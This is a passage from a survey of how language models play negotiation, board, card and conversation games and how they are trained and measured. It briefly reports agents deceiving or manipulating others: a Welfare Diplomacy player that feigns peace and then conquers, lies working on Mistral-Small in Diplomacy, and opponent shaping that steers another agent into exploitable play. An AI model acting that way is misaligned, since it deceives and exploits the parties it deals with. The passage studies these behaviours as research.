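The proposer chose the plan that would have given it 77 points. The requesting party vetoed that plan, which would have given it 33 points instead of the fallback's 42, so everyone got the fallback. The proposer could have had 57 points with the other compromise. It saw all the payoffs and knew that it needed three votes, so it could have predicted the veto just by comparing the requesting party's two payoffs.

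Only 6 of 60 such games with Qwen3-Next-80B ended in a plan that benefited everyone. Ali then showed a second copy of the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, and the number rose to 31. This simple hint had a large effect, but two of the four plans in each game benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered one about half the time. Across both sets of games, the voters passed all 37 offers that benefited everyone, and the party that stood to lose vetoed the other 83.

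An earlier set of 12 games with GPT-4.1, each played with two versions of the messages, compared voting rules. Majority voting passed 15 of 24 offers, all at some group's expense, while unanimity passed two, both good for everyone. Unanimity protected the minority mostly by blocking change. In the game in the table, the vetoed plan also had the largest total. If the proposer could have promised 10 of its 77 points to the requesting party, all three parties would have been better off than with the fallback. The requesting party would need to be able to rely on that promise, as with the contracts in CoopEval.

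*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six countries that negotiate over tariffs and shares of each other's imports once a year for five years. The program carries out any valid terms that two countries sign, so unlike players in Diplomacy, neither can simply break its word. A deal also affects countries that had no part in it. If an importer grants one supplier 30% of its imports, the other suppliers have to divide the remaining 70%. That supplier may also turn out to lack the capacity to deliver.

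An agent that only reasoned step by step reached agreement 75% of the time but scored 57.1 out of 100 on the benchmark's index of economic health. An agent that also kept a record of its partners and the results of earlier agreements scored 68.8. Over 20 successive runs it improved from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version that couldn't carry lessons from one run to the next reached 65.2. Dealing with the same partners again seems to help an agent that remembers what happened. However, because the researchers chose the index's weights themselves and the countries compete for supplies, a better score for one country needn't mean a larger surplus for all.

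Threats have received the least attention. In the opening example, a seller who could credibly refuse anything below 69 would get 69, because the buyer still gains 1 by accepting. If the buyer has made a similar commitment to pay no more than 41, there is no deal. Smithline's Tough strategy is a commitment of this kind, but none of the studies above was designed to test when a model treats a threat as credible, or when it carries one out even though doing so leaves it worse off.

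Liang and Xu's work on patience comes closest to such a test. Economic theory predicts that the more patient side will get more. In Ariel Rubinstein's standard 1982 model of alternating offers, a discount factor of 0.9 means that a dollar agreed in the next round is worth 90 cents now. If the proposer's factor is δ₁ and the responder's is δ₂, the proposer gets (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂) of the surplus. That is 53% when both factors are 0.9, and 71% when the responder's falls to 0.8.

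Liang and Xu told both agents how patient each side was, and these numbers explained 90% of the variation in the division that their design produced, far more than capability did. Users can write any level of patience into a prompt, regardless of how much they would really lose by waiting. Liang and Xu gave the other agent this number as a fact about the game, but a real opponent would have to decide whether to believe it.

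## Board, card and conversation games

Researchers can come close to identifying the best move in chess, but they can rarely say what the best offer in a negotiation would have been. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, estimates each side's chance of winning after every move, so researchers can see where a model went wrong. This is one reason board, card and conversation games take up so much space in the surveys.

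These games have fixed rules and a clear winner, so nobody has to judge how well a model played. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, adds that games get harder as the competition improves, whereas an exam stops being useful once most models get nearly full marks. Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle set up Game Arena, a public platform where language models play each other.

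### Who gains when somebody wins

A win in chess is worth 1 point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. The two players' points always add up to 1, so the game is zero-sum. Poker moves money between players, so it is also zero-sum unless the house takes a cut.

Werewolf and Avalon are contests between two teams. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves. They kill another player each night, and all the survivors vote each day on whom to expel. In Avalon, a hidden minority tries to sabotage the missions of a loyal majority. In both games, teammates win or lose together, so their interests coincide, and the two teams' interests conflict completely.

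| Game | Players | How their interests relate | Hidden information | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 2 | Zero-sum | None | None |
| Poker | 2 or more | Zero-sum | Cards | Little |
| Werewolf, Avalon | Two teams | Common interest within a team, zero-sum between teams | Roles | Central |
| Diplomacy | 7 | Constant-sum overall, with temporary alliances | Plans and private messages | Central |
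| Welfare Diplomacy | 7 | General-sum | Plans and private messages | Central |

Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) call Werewolf general-sum in *Game Arena*. Their version has six players on the village team and two werewolves. If each winner gets 1 point, the total is 6 when the village wins and 2 when the werewolves win, so it isn't constant. But if the winners split a single point equally, the total is always 1, and no player has a reason to play differently. Players would have mixed motives if they also cared about their own survival, because a villager might then put its own safety before the team's, but *Game Arena* prompts models to put the team's victory first.

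These games involve a lot of cooperation, but its purpose is to beat other players. In Werewolf, the village team includes a Seer, who learns another player's role each night, and a Doctor, who can protect somebody from the werewolves. Under the usual rules, the Seer can identify itself at once and rely on the Doctor's protection every night, which helps the village at the werewolves' expense. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro play all eight parts, the village won 73% of 500 games. After they made several rule changes, including a ban on protecting the same player two nights in a row, the village won 57%.

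### GTBench and the models of 2024

The ten games in GTBench, one of the best-known early tests, are also mostly zero-sum. *GTBENCH* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classifies six as zero-sum: tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Nim, the board game Breakthrough, Liar's Dice, and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. A seventh, Pig, is usually a dice race with one winner, which would make it zero-sum too. The other three are an auction, a negotiation and the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

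In most of the games, the models played 50 matches against a program that uses Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses each move by simulating continuations (here 1,000) and favouring the moves that turn out well. On a scale where −1 means losing every match and 0 means an even record, every model, including GPT-4, scored −1 in tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Breakthrough and Nim, which have no chance or hidden information. This is a very poor result, since a careful player can always force a draw in tic-tac-toe. GPT-4's most common errors were failing to carry out its own sensible plan (45%) and overlooking an immediate win for either side (33%).

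In games with chance or hidden information, the models mostly scored close to 0, and GPT-4 beat the program at Kuhn poker. Duan and colleagues conclude that models remain competitive in such games. However, luck also hides differences in skill. Kuhn poker uses only three cards, so the deal decides many hands whatever the players do, and even a poor player often wins. The program was probably weaker there too, since tree search is close to perfect in the four board games but less suited to hidden cards. The result for Liar's Dice supports the explanation based on luck. The players' dice are hidden, but Duan and colleagues note that the two-player game involves very little chance, and the models lost nearly every match.

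Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues later listed GTBench among studies that consistently show models doing even worse when information is hidden, but GTBench found the opposite.

### Chess since then

Language models now show some skill at games with full information, such as chess. The usual measure of strength in chess is the Elo rating. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, which is 0.76 for a lead of 200 and 0.91 for a lead of 400. *LLM CHESS* (2025) rated the strongest model it tested, OpenAI's o3 on a low reasoning setting, at about 758. In *ChessArena* (2026), none of 13 models beat a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random.

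By October 2026, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen had rated GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), based on 32 games each against eight chess programs. They used the scale of the chess website Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. Under the rating formula, a grandmaster at that level would score about 95% against Gemini.

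An independent leaderboard, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, includes newer models. It rates Gemini 4 Carbon at 2243, GPT-6 Astra at 1996 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867. These ratings are rough, since Gemini's and Claude's are based on 13 and 11 games. The site also rates GPT-5.6 Sol at 1587, almost 500 points below Bhaskar and colleagues' estimate. The improvement over time is more certain because it appears within a single scale. The same site rates o3, from April 2025, at 1334, about 900 points below Gemini 4 Carbon.

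Memory explains only part of this skill. In Game Arena's chess, all the models favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence, and stayed roughly level until the middle of the game. Weaker models then fell behind and tried more and more illegal moves. The ranking hardly changed when the researchers started each game from one of 20 common openings, so the best models weren't just repeating one opening they knew well.

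Specialised programs are still much stronger than the leading language models. Bhaskar and colleagues connected a small language model to a chess network. Early in training, the combined system was rated 1782, while a version without the network lost every game. After further training, the combined system reached a rating of 2697 with about a thousandth as many parameters as the leading models.

### Poker and Werewolf

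Ten models released in 2025 played two-player Texas Hold'em poker in Game Arena, with 20,000 hands for each pair. Each pair played every deal twice, swapping cards the second time, which cancels much of the luck. GPT-5.2 did best, winning 47 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of two compulsory bets). GPT-5 mini lost 95 per 100 hands, more than the maximum of 75 it would have lost by folding every hand.

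The ten models played a zero-sum game, and GPT-5 mini accounts for two thirds of all the losses, so a high total may just mean that a model was good at taking money from one weak opponent. Grok 4 came third although it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. GPT-5.2's lead is more convincing because it beat all nine.

None of the models played against a professional or a specialised program such as Libratus, which had beaten top professionals at this form of poker by 2018. The results therefore show which model was best but not how good it was. They also can't confirm or refute GTBench's suggestion that models still do relatively well when cards are hidden.

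Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran 31,472 games of Werewolf with eight models. Some roles are easier to win with than others, so they estimated how much each model contributed in each role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did badly as the Seer, which suggests they had trouble sharing what they knew without attracting suspicion. The table shows the eight models that played all three games. The chess ratings use Game Arena's own scale, on which the weakest model is rated 0.

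| | Chess rating | Poker, big blinds won per 100 hands | Werewolf rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 47 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 27 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −95 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 18 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 13 | 5 |

Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker, where it folded too often. Claude Opus 4.5 was weak at chess but made a profit at poker. Newer models have replaced these, but the results give good reason to doubt that any one game measures general strategic ability.

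### Diplomacy with a planner and without one

In Diplomacy, the first player to hold 18 supply centres wins, and a player can keep one military unit for each centre. Meta's 2022 Diplomacy program, Cicero, combined a planning module with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters. The planner used the board and the players' messages to predict what everybody would do, then chose Cicero's moves. The language model received these intended moves and wrote messages to match. If Cicero planned to support a French attack, for example, the language model could offer France that support and ask for something in return.

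Cicero finished in the top 10% of players in online games against people. Feng and colleagues report that it built alliances by discussing long-term strategy and persuaded others by proposing moves that helped both sides. But *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues that found Cicero succeeded mainly through better strategy rather than better communication. If so, Cicero's success was mostly due to its planner and is weak evidence of what a language model can do by itself.

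Duffy and colleagues tested ordinary language models on Diplomacy without a planner or special training. Their software describes the position in words and lists every legal move. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model called Devstral-Small. o3 and Kimi-K2 did best, though the game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders. The opponents were weak, so the test can't show how the models would do against people or Cicero.

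When players could not send messages, o3 clearly outscored Kimi-K2, but its lead nearly disappeared when they could. Even with a large army, o3 stayed on good terms with the other players, and Duffy and colleagues suggest that this made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. In standard Diplomacy, a player can lose by being this loyal.

In Diplomacy, Devstral-Small won three out of ten games as France with the basic prompt, and nine out of ten with a more aggressive prompt that treated defensive orders as failures. In another experiment, various models played Turkey and had to win over its neighbours, which all regarded it as an enemy. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better on Mistral-Small, which played the neighbours, than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness.

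### The same board with different scoring

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) keeps the map and moves of Diplomacy but changes the players' goal. At the end of each year, players get a point for every supply centre they hold beyond their number of military units. The game stops after a fixed number of years with no winner, and players try to collect as many points as they can.

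Suppose Ann and Ben are neighbours with five centres each, and the game lasts ten years. If both keep five units, neither ever scores. If both cut back to one unit in the first year, each gets 4 points a year. Ben could also wait until Ann has disarmed, take three of her centres in the second year and then cut back to one unit himself.

| | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay armed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
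| Both disarm in year 1 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Ben attacks in year 2, then disarms | 13 | 63 | 76 |

In standard Diplomacy, Ben's attack is good play because it brings him three centres closer to 18. Under the new scoring, he still gains if nobody responds, but the attack reduces the total. If he expects the other players to retaliate, he does better to keep the peace. A skilled player therefore has to disarm early enough to collect points without becoming an easy target, and has to help punish anybody who attacks.

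Mukobi and colleagues proved that this can work on a simplified map with at least six players. In their equilibria, all players disarm in an agreed year and then join forces to seize the centres of anyone who breaks the peace. Everyone does better the earlier they disarm. The plan can fail if the agreed year is two years before the end, because an attacker may then profit before the others have time to retaliate. On another simplified map, two players border the same unclaimed centre. A different player gets it in each of the two efficient equilibria, so they face the same kind of disagreement as in the Battle of the Sexes.

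The experiments used models from 2023 and only five games per condition. When seven copies of the same model played together, GPT-4 achieved the highest welfare, and only GPT-4 and Claude 2 did better than random play. Players took far fewer centres from each other than in standard Diplomacy. The prompts changed along with the rules, so some of this difference may come from the wording rather than the incentives.

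The peace was also easy to exploit. Mukobi and colleagues designed a player that behaved peacefully until the others had few units left, or until three years had passed. It then switched to a program trained on standard Diplomacy and started conquering. Near the end it disarmed again to collect points. A single such player could profit at the others' expense. The language models failed to defend themselves or organize a response, and kept describing the attacker as peaceful long after the attacks began.

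This weakness doesn't show up when a model plays only with copies of itself, because none of the copies attacks. Later models may be less trusting, since most of them retaliated as soon as the other player exploited them in the repeated prisoner's dilemmas described earlier. But Welfare Diplomacy is harder, because several players have to notice the threat and agree on a response.

### From winning to making deals

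Kelly argues that Werewolf tests the communication and negotiation skills agents need to work with people and other agents. It does test some of these skills, since a good player compares what others say with how they vote, notices lies and persuades people, all of which would help a buyer deal with a dishonest seller. But villagers have nothing left to disagree about once they know who is on their side, whereas a buyer and a seller who trust each other completely still have to settle on a price.

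Game theory gives a deeper reason for caution in generalizing from poker or chess to other games. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain average result against any opponent. A player who uses one in two-player poker, with equal chances of playing from either seat, at least breaks even on average without knowing anything about the other player. Outside zero-sum games, there is no such guarantee. In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, a player who goes to the football, as one equilibrium requires, gets nothing if the other goes to the ballet. The right choice depends on what the other player expects, and skill at poker or chess is little help in finding that out.

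Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues say that future games on their platform should test abilities including negotiation and mixed-motive cooperation. Results elsewhere suggest that such games would produce different rankings. GPT-5.2 beat all nine of its opponents at poker, but in CoopEval it regularly failed to reach the better equilibrium in a stag hunt, a far simpler game.

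## Methods for making language models better players

Researchers have tried to improve how language models play by changing the text a model reads, the program around it and the weights it learned in training. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers tests of how well models understand what others believe, sorts the methods into prompting and fine-tuning (further training for a particular task). *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* adds methods borrowed from game theory, and Feng and colleagues distinguish improving a model's beliefs about other players from improving its reasoning. The reported gains are often large, but researchers have mostly measured them on small or now outdated models.

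### Showing the model how to reason

Prompting needs the fewest resources of these methods because it changes only the text given to the model. In *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models*, Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman (2023) wrote a program that turns simple games into worked examples, and put two of these in the prompt before the game to be solved. The examples demonstrate search (going through what each player could do), value (working out what each outcome is worth to each player) and, where something is hidden, belief (inferring it from the evidence). For instance, a player who took a book rather than balls nine times out of ten probably likes books more.

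The prompt also states that the opponent is naive, meaning it picks the option with the highest average payoff against random play. Suppose the model plays Ann in the Battle of the Sexes. Football gives Ben 1 or 0, so 0.5 on average, and ballet gives him 2 or 0, so 1 on average. A naive Ben goes to the ballet, and Ann's best reply is to join him.

With this prompt, Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, found the best reply in all 35 games where both players move once, at the same time. It found the best reply in 10 of them with no examples, 17 when told to think step by step, and 13 with two examples that gave only the answers. In two-stage games, it found the best reply in 27 out of 30 with this prompt and in 8 to 11 with the others.

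These scores measure the model's replies to one assumed opponent. If Ben were a copy of the model with the same prompt, he would expect a naive Ann to choose football and would go there to meet her, while she went to the ballet to meet him. Both would get nothing despite reasoning correctly from the prompt.

More elaborate prompts don't always help. *Position* (2024), a critique of theory-of-mind benchmarks, tested prompting schemes in which the model reflects on earlier rounds or writes down plans and insights. These schemes did slightly worse than a plain request for step-by-step reasoning when the model had to adapt to a partner.

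### Leaving the price to a rule

Another approach takes part of the decision away from the model. *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2024) had models haggle against ChatGPT over 930 Amazon products. As buyers, the models often agreed to prices above their own budgets. Even GPT-4 made a loss overall and would have done better by refusing every deal.

Xia and colleagues' remedy, OG-Narrator, uses a fixed rule to set each of the buyer's offers and a language model to turn the offer into a sentence. The goal is to increase the buyer's profit, and the rule doesn't learn anything about the seller. The buyer's deal rate rose from 26.67% to 88.88%. They also report a tenfold increase in profits, which is hard to interpret when buyers like GPT-4 start from a loss. Cicero also separated planning from writing, though its planner was far more sophisticated.

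A rule like this would now make most models perform worse. In TERMS-Bench, the price-bargaining benchmark described earlier, a similarly simple rule did better than GPT-4o-mini but worse than all 12 newer models. A program that only blocks offers beyond the user's limit is still useful, because some models in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament sold at a loss.

### Keeping a model of the opponent

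An agent can also keep an explicit record of how a particular opponent seems to decide. In *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), this record is a diagram that starts with an arrow from everything the agent can see to the opponent's next move. After each move, the language model suggests what the opponent may have been thinking, and the program adds this as an intermediate step, such as the average that the opponent expects in a guessing game. The program counts how often each step comes up and drops the rare ones.

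The language model predicts the opponent's next move by working through the diagram from the observations to the action. At each step, it receives examples of similar reasoning that led to correct predictions about the same opponent. The agent then uses the prediction to choose its own move.

Cao and colleagues tested SOM with GPT-4o in the game where players guess 0.8 times the average. Averaged over several kinds of opponent, SOM won 53% of the time, compared with 45% for a prompt based on level-k reasoning, 35% for step-by-step prompting and 8% for GPT-4o alone. They then added SOM's parts one at a time against an opponent that reasoned step by step. GPT-4o alone won 4% of the time, the bare arrows raised this to 19%, the intermediate steps to 51%, and the remaining parts to 61%. Most of the gain therefore came from the intermediate steps, which prompt the model to consider what lay behind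 each move.

The finished diagram and its examples also work for other models. When Cao and colleagues gave them to the much smaller Llama 3 8B, its win rate against the same opponent rose from 7% to 31%. But the diagram contains unverified guesses about the opponent's reasons. The experiments also included no reasoning model, and a model that already considers its opponent at length may gain much less.

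### Solvers wrapped around the model

Several researchers have used language models to propose strategies within game theory's established procedures for finding good ones. Rock-paper-scissors shows how these procedures differ. A player who only counters the latest strategy moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, without end.

In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each new strategy is instead the best response to the average of all earlier strategies. If the first strategy in rock-paper-scissors is rock, the best response is paper. After one rock and one paper, paper is still best because it beats rock and ties with paper. After one rock and two papers, scissors does as well as paper. As the history grows, each new strategy changes the average less, and the average approaches the equilibrium of one third each.

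Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) keep a list of strategies and treat the choice among them as a small game. In rock-paper-scissors, if the list contains only rock and paper, the equilibrium is always to play paper. The procedure then adds scissors, the best response to paper. With all three on the list, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and the procedure stops because no strategy beats that mix.

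In *Game of Thoughts*, Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 propose answers while ordinary code managed one of three procedures. In Colonel Blotto, each player divides eight units among three battlefields, and whoever wins more battlefields wins the game. Without the procedures, the two plans the model chose most often put all eight units on one battlefield, which can at best draw. With any of the three, its payoff was at least as high as with a plain or step-by-step prompt.

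The table shows final exploitability (lower is better). In the tennis game, two coaches each rank four players of different strength, who then meet in that order. In the auction, all bidders pay their bids, including the losers.

| | Answering the latest strategy | Fictitious play | PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colonel Blotto | 1 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Tennis coach | 1 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
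| All-pay auction | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.06 |

Answering the latest strategy led to cycles that repeated every three rounds in Colonel Blotto and every four in the tennis game. Neither of the other procedures is always better. The zeros in the first row mean that the model always defected. Nobody can exploit a player that always defects, but two such players end up worse off than two cooperators.

A negotiation has no short list of moves, so *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses strategies written in plain language. One agent represents each party. In every round, a language model summarizes each party's earlier strategies, and each agent writes a strategy that responds to the summaries of the other parties' strategies. The summaries replace the average of past strategies that fictitious play normally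 uses. After four rounds, a summary of each agent's strategies becomes its final strategy.

With Qwen3.5-35B as the model, the method averaged 0.533 against eight other methods across 13 games and negotiations. The same model averaged 0.500 when it answered once and 0.527 when prompted to reason about the other side. The gain in robustness was larger. When an opponent had ten rounds to look for weaknesses, the method's worst average score was 0.421, compared with 0.355 for the single answer and 0.369 for the prompt.

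Shen and colleagues list general-sum payoffs among the conditions that suit their method. But the four games in which it scored highest against the other methods were Pig, Kuhn poker, Liar's Dice and a resource exchange, all zero-sum or constant-sum under the usual scoring. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a version that responded only to the latest strategy did far better (0.899 against 0.500), because it settled on defecting. Solvers also need each side's preferences as input, but a negotiator is often still trying to find those out.

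### Why self-play has a clear target only in some games

Unlike the methods described so far, reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. The model plays many games, and training makes the choices that led to good results more likely. In self-play, the model plays against a copy of itself, so the opponent improves at the same rate and never becomes too easy to beat.

For two-player zero-sum games, theory says what this process should aim at. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with a finite number of strategies has a value v. If u is Ann's payoff, and x and y are the two players' strategies, which may involve chance, then

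max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v.

So Ann can guarantee herself v on average, as in the poker example earlier, and Ben can hold her to v. Suppose two separate training runs find different equilibria. Ann's strategy from one run earns her at least v on average, and Ben's strategy from the other allows her at most v, so she averages exactly v when they play each other. This holds whichever equilibrium each player's strategy comes from.

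In the Battle of the Sexes, a model trained by self-play can fail to coordinate with a model from another training run. One run may teach both copies to go to the football, and another may teach them to go to the ballet. Each model coordinates perfectly with its own copy, but if Ann comes from the football run and Ben from the ballet run, they go to different events. Ann can guarantee herself an average of 2/3 of a point by choosing football a third of the time, but she would get 1 point by joining Ben at the ballet. She can't learn what a stranger expects from self-play, because she has only played with copies of herself.

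The solvers have the same problem. Fictitious play always approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that it can cycle forever in other games. Shen and colleagues leave open which equilibrium their version would reach when a game has several.

### What self-play has achieved with language models

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a zero-sum negotiation game. One model plays both sides, receiving 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, so the method keeps a running average of the results for each role and rewards the model only for beating that average. Without this correction, the models soon stopped writing out any reasoning.

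The main results are for exams rather than games. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of maths and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, whereas training it to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model raised the average only to 39.7%. Training against a fixed opponent worked less well. The win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rose from 0% to 62.5%, but the gains on other tasks levelled off once the model had found that opponent's weaknesses.

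Self-play raised a base model's average win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash over six games from 18.7% to 59.5%. An ordinary instruction-tuned model won 57.6% without self-play and did better at the negotiation game (46.2% versus 33.2%). Much of what self-play taught the base model may therefore be what normal chat training already provides.

In *Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026), the model also earns a reward for understanding its opponent. Before each move, it writes down what the opponent was trying to do, what the opponent expects, what the model itself intends to do and what the opponent will do next. The opponent learns at the same time, and its notes are available during training. The program can therefore check the model's guesses about the opponent and add an accuracy score to the game's result.

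This raised Qwen3-4B's score at Kuhn poker from 71 to 94 out of 100 when it played first against an equilibrium strategy. GPT-5 mini scored 78 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 92. In a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, the score rose from 58 to 80. The skill carried over only partly to new games. After training on tic-tac-toe, the model scored 70 at Connect Four against a weak program, up from 63, while GPT-5 mini scored nearly 100. All the games were purely competitive or purely cooperative. In a mixed-motive game, a model could use an accurate prediction to cooperate with the other player or to exploit them, and would earn the same reward for accuracy either way.

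In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) compared different incentives within one game. Two players divide books, hats and balls that they value differently, and get nothing if they fail to agree. If X is a player's own points and Y is the other's, the player's reward is X + λY. With λ = 1 the game is fully cooperative, with λ = −1 it is zero-sum, and with λ = 0 each player cares only about their own points. In each of up to ten rounds, GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself, and the researchers then trained it on the conversations that scored above average.

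| Average score | With a copy, before | With a copy, after | With people, before | With people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points only (λ = 0) | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Fully cooperative (λ = 1) | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

In the zero-sum version, where the theory is strongest, the model learned to reach agreements with itself but got no better against GPT-4. The theory assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, so this result doesn't refute it. At the start, GPT-3.5 agreed with its copy in only 6.8% of games, partly because it invented items and submitted invalid proposals. Most of the improvement came from learning to follow the rules, and Liao and colleagues found no sign that self-play taught negotiating tactics.

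The trained model did worse with unfamiliar partners. In the cooperative game, it reached a Pareto-efficient deal 89.6% of the time with a copy of itself but only 38.0% of the time with people. Some of this gap is due to people misreading the game.

### Influencing how the other side learns

When a game has several equilibria, one player may be able to push the other towards the equilibrium it prefers. Opponent shaping trains an agent to do this by accounting for the other player's learning. An early method, LOLA, built the opponent's learning rule into the agent's own updates, and two such agents learned to play tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But LOLA assumes that the agent knows the opponent's learning rule, and it accounts only for the agent's immediate effect on the opponent's learning.

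Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, developed a version of opponent shaping for language models that avoids both limits. Two copies of a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, play five games of 20 rounds each. One copy, the ordinary learner, updates its weights after every game to earn more in each game. The other, the shaper, updates only after all five, to maximize its total. The shaper's prompt includes the last round and the number of times each outcome has occurred so far, which shows how the other player's behaviour is changing.

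The game of Chicken shows why shaping another player's learning can help. Two drivers head towards each other, and each prefers to go straight while the other swerves, but a crash is worst for both. Two ordinary learners settled on one of the two equilibria, and which one varied from run to run. A shaper can gain overall despite a few crashes in the early games if the other driver learns from them to swerve in the later ones.

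In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other. A shaper instead led its opponent into exploitable play, and did the same in matching pennies and Chicken. In the stag hunt and a cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma, shaping led both players to better results. Agents that retrain on their own past dealings are most at risk, since a trading partner could teach them to give in. An agent with fixed weights that keeps notes may also be vulnerable, but this experiment tested only changes in weights.

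### What reasoning models have made less necessary

Of these methods, worked demonstrations of search have probably lost the most usefulness. Reasoning models go through the options without being prompted to, and in Kader and Lee's guessing games they reasoned further ahead than standard models without any examples. Self-play also adds less to a model that has already learned to reason. In SPIRAL, it raised the average exam score of a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 only from 60.4% to 61.8%.

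Prompts can still help when they direct the model to a question it would otherwise skip. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), telling the model to reason about its opponent substantially improved the baseline method's results. Ali's simple hint about how many groups would gain from each plan also had a large effect.

More reasoning isn't always better either. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2026 comparison by Gong and colleagues in which accuracy on theory-of-mind tests tended to fall as models reasoned for longer. It also reports that a method with shorter, more structured reasoning beat early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on several such tests. This gives some support to explicit opponent models like SOM, although nobody in these studies has tried one on the strongest current models.

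Beyond better prompts, *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* called for skills that carry over from one game to another, and Hao and colleagues called for strategies that keep improving through play. Strat-Reasoner's results at Connect Four suggest that training on one small game produces only limited carry-over to others. The trained model scored higher at Connect Four than larger open models such as Qwen3-32B, but lower than GPT-5 mini.

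Training for a single task is more promising, especially for companies that want a cheap model for one job. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a 30-billion-parameter seller's deal rate from 35.5% to 82.8% and eliminated its below-cost sales, which had occurred in 14.8% of cases. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies similar training to a buyer who doesn't know the seller's cost. The reward in such training is easy to calculate from the price, but it measures only one side's gain, so a model can increase it by taking a larger share of the gains from a deal as well as by closing more worthwhile deals.

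## How strategic behaviour is measured and how far the results can be trusted

Researchers use at least seven measures of strategic play, and these can rank the same players in opposite orders, so the choice of measure can determine which model looks best. Scores also depend on the wording of the prompt, the opponent and how famous the game is, sometimes more than on the payoffs.

### What each measure counts

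The simplest measure is the win rate, the share of games that a player wins. It ignores the margin of victory, and it depends on who the opponents are. Outside zero-sum games, a good player may never win a game. Tit-for-tat can't finish a repeated prisoner's dilemma ahead of its opponent, because it defects only after the opponent has done so. Yet it earned the most total points in the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980.

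Duan and colleagues score the ten games of GTBench by normalised relative advantage (NRA). If fᵢ(m) is a model's score in match m and fₒ(m) is its opponent's, then

NRA = (Σ fᵢ(m) − Σ fₒ(m)) / (Σ fᵢ(m) + Σ fₒ(m)),

where each sum runs over all the matches. In zero-sum games, a win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. A model with 30 wins, 10 draws and 10 losses has 35 points to its opponent's 15, so its NRA is 20/50, or 0.4.

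In other games, f is the reward each player earns, and the measure works less well. Adding 10 points to every payoff doesn't change anyone's best move, but it brings every NRA closer to zero because the denominator grows. Negative rewards can also push the result outside its supposed range of −1 to 1.

Skill ratings such as Elo turn results against many opponents into one number. Duan and colleagues use them only for zero-sum games, but even there one number can mislead. Suppose three players always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively. If they play each other equally often, they all get the same rating, which implies that each match is even, although the winner of every match is certain.

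Some measures compare play with an equilibrium. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) uses "Nash distance", which measures how far the frequencies of each player's actions are from those in the nearest equilibrium. It is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two sets of frequencies. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is 0 if both players always defect and 2 if both always cooperate.

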